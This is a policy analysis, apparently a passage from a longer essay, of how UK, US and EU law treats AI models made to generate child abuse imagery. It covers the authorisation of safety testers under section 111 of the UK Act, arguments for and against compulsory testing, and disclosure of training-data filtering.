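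The UK government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets offenders who optimise models specifically to make abuse material. This suggests that an ordinary image generator doesn't count, even though offenders can misuse one to create abuse images. The assurance comes from a factsheet, which doesn't bind a court, but the wording of the Act supports it, because the developer of a general-purpose model did not make it for that use.

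A platform that stores a user's model commits no offence if it didn't know what the model was and promptly removes it, or blocks access to it, once it finds out. This gives platforms little reason to examine the models they store. The Act also makes directors and managers personally liable if their company commits the offence with their consent.

Researchers face a bigger problem than developers. A researcher who downloads an abusive model to study it would possess an illegal image generator, and one who retrains an ordinary model on abuse imagery to see whether a safeguard holds would be making one. The Act gives a defence to people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and to the intelligence services and Ofcom. A safety researcher might rely on crime prevention, but would have to prove it in court. This defence applies only to the charge about the generator, not to a separate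 charge for any images the test produced.

The official text still listed Section 72 as not in force in late August 2026. Only some of the Act's provisions took effect on 29 June, although Kingsley Napley wrote that the Act would take effect then. One of these provisions makes it a crime to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images of adults without their consent. The offence carries up to three years in prison, and suppliers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent such use. This gives the maker of an image tool a direct legal reason to build in safeguards. The child abuse offence has no such defence, so a general developer has to rely on its purpose in making the model.

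### The power to authorise testers

The Act also deals with testing. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that the existing law either prevented companies from testing for abuse imagery or put them at significant legal risk if they did, so developers could not tell when their safeguards failed. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that testers could be prosecuted if they created illegal images during a test.

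The original bill allowed testing only to investigate child abuse image generators. In November 2025 the government proposed a broader power that also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to another peer). The final list of offences includes possessing a manual on how to abuse children, so the power could also let testers check whether a language model would write one.

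The power is in section 111, and using it takes several steps:

1. Ministers write regulations that create a legal defence for authorised testers. They must consult the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters within those authorities' powers.
2. Both Houses of Parliament approve the regulations.
3. The Secretary of State authorises particular organisations and sets conditions. Parliament doesn't vote on these decisions, because the government wants to be able to add or change testers quickly.
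4. The organisations carry out tests, and may have to pay fees that cover the cost of authorising and supervising them.
5. If a tester breaks the conditions, the Secretary of State can suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The regulations may also make the breach a crime punishable by a fine.

Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only allows ministers to create the defence. By late August the government appeared not to have made any regulations or named any testers. Until it does both, a British developer that generates an abuse image during a test has no more protection than it had before the Act.

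The UK government has said it could authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to test models. AISI expects a "small number" of testers and is helping the Home Office design the conditions, which should prevent images from leaking, limit what testers may do and protect their wellbeing. AISI says most companies have so far had to use indirect and imperfect methods.

Even a few testers could make those indirect methods much better. An authorised organisation could run the same models through a proxy test, an image-free test and a direct test, and publish how closely the results agree, without releasing any images. If the glasses proxy predicted the real success rate well, every other developer could use it with more confidence, and if it didn't, researchers would know to look for another. This comparison may be more valuable than certifying individual models, because it would also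 help developers who never receive authorisation.

The power has limits that the regulations may not be able to fix. It covers "testing technology", which seems to include attacking a safeguard to see whether it holds. It less clearly covers training a model on abuse material to build a safeguard, which many methods for resisting retraining require. The defence is also part of British law, so it would not protect a team that ran the same test in California.

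### Should testing be compulsory?

The Act allows authorised organisations to test models but doesn't require anyone to. It also doesn't require any particular response when a model fails. The safety protocol from AISI and Thorn offers guidance on how to act on test results, but developers can ignore it.

The NSPCC wanted compulsory testing from the start. Police Professional's *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* says the IWF wants the government to make developers evaluate and safeguard models before release, and cites a poll showing 82% support. Polls like this are better evidence of public concern than of support for a particular law, since few people would oppose a safety check when the question doesn't mention its drawbacks. In the IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026), chief executive Kerry Smith calls for safety by design to be a "non-negotiable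 standard", with governments setting clear rules. ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* shows that the charity was still asking companies to test their models after the Act had passed.

The best argument for making testing compulsory is that voluntary testing mostly attracts developers who are already careful. The operator of Grok had a tiny safety team, so the option to apply for authorisation would probably have changed little there.

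But compulsory testing is hard to combine with a small group of authorised testers. Hundreds of developers release or adapt image models. If each had to test directly, the government would have to authorise many more organisations to create abuse material, which would make leaks more likely and expose more staff to the images. Exempting small developers would leave out some of the people who adapt open-weight models. A more workable rule would require every developer to run proxy tests and publish the results, while an authorised body tested the most widely used models directly. Kale and colleagues ask for a milder rule, a compulsory assessment of the risks to children before deployment, which would not require anyone to generate illegal images.

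Neither rule would cover a modified model that someone uploads after the original has passed its test. A developer could meet every requirement and still release an open-weight model that users can retrain. A compulsory test of an open-weight model should therefore measure how easily the model can be changed as well as what it does at release.

### The United States and the European Union

The US system that Kale and colleagues describe has no equivalent of the British power. They want policymakers to create a secure way for vetted institutions to test whether models can produce abuse material, and to make people liable if they intentionally develop or distribute models built to produce it. Together, these measures would resemble the two main parts of the British Act.

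Lawmakers could also create a safe harbour, a rule that protects anyone who tests in good faith and meets certain conditions. This would let university researchers and small companies take part without waiting for a minister's approval. However, an offender caught with abuse images could claim to have been testing a model, and prosecutors would have to disprove it. Authorisation in advance avoids that problem because prosecutors can check whether the tester is on the list. The British approach therefore seems safer for tests that try to generate abuse images. A safe harbour makes more sense for research such as studying the weights of a suspicious model, where the researcher has no reason to possess any images.

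IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) reported in March that European Union legislators were negotiating new criminal rules on generated material, and urged them to criminalise AI-generated abuse material in all its forms. If they do so without an exception for authorised testing, the law will make safeguards harder to check, even as it makes offenders easier to prosecute. The EU's ban on AI nudification tools, which applies from 2 December 2026, makes such checks more important, because a company needs to know whether its image editor can undress a child.

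The EU also has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. A voluntary code can recommend thorough evaluations, but it cannot permit a test that a member state's criminal law forbids. Technical standards cannot permit such a test either. In 2025 the engineering association IEEE sent a recommended practice on child safety in generative AI to a ballot, but such a document is advice to engineers and gives them no legal protection.

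Liability rules can discourage testing too. In Germany, for instance, helping someone commit a crime is an offence only if the helper acts intentionally, so a provider's criminal liability for its users' images depends largely on what it knew and accepted. A provider that tests its model and finds a weakness can no longer say it was unaware of the risk. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting providers that look for weaknesses and fix them promptly.

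### Making developers disclose how they cleaned their data

Governments can require some evidence without changing the law on abuse images. Kale and colleagues want developers to disclose whether they filtered their training data for abuse material, and cite measures from the European Commission and eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, as examples. A developer can describe its filtering without possessing, viewing or generating anything illegal.

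A useful disclosure would name the hash lists and types of classifier the developer used, give their measured error rates, and state how many files the developer removed and how many of them reviewers confirmed as abuse material. Amazon has published part of this information, including figures showing that nearly all of its flags were false alarms. Nobody could have learned that from a statement that the company had scanned its data, so a yes-or-no answer would not be enough. The developer of one popular video model published only a single sentence about its filtering, which gave outsiders no way to judge how well it had worked.
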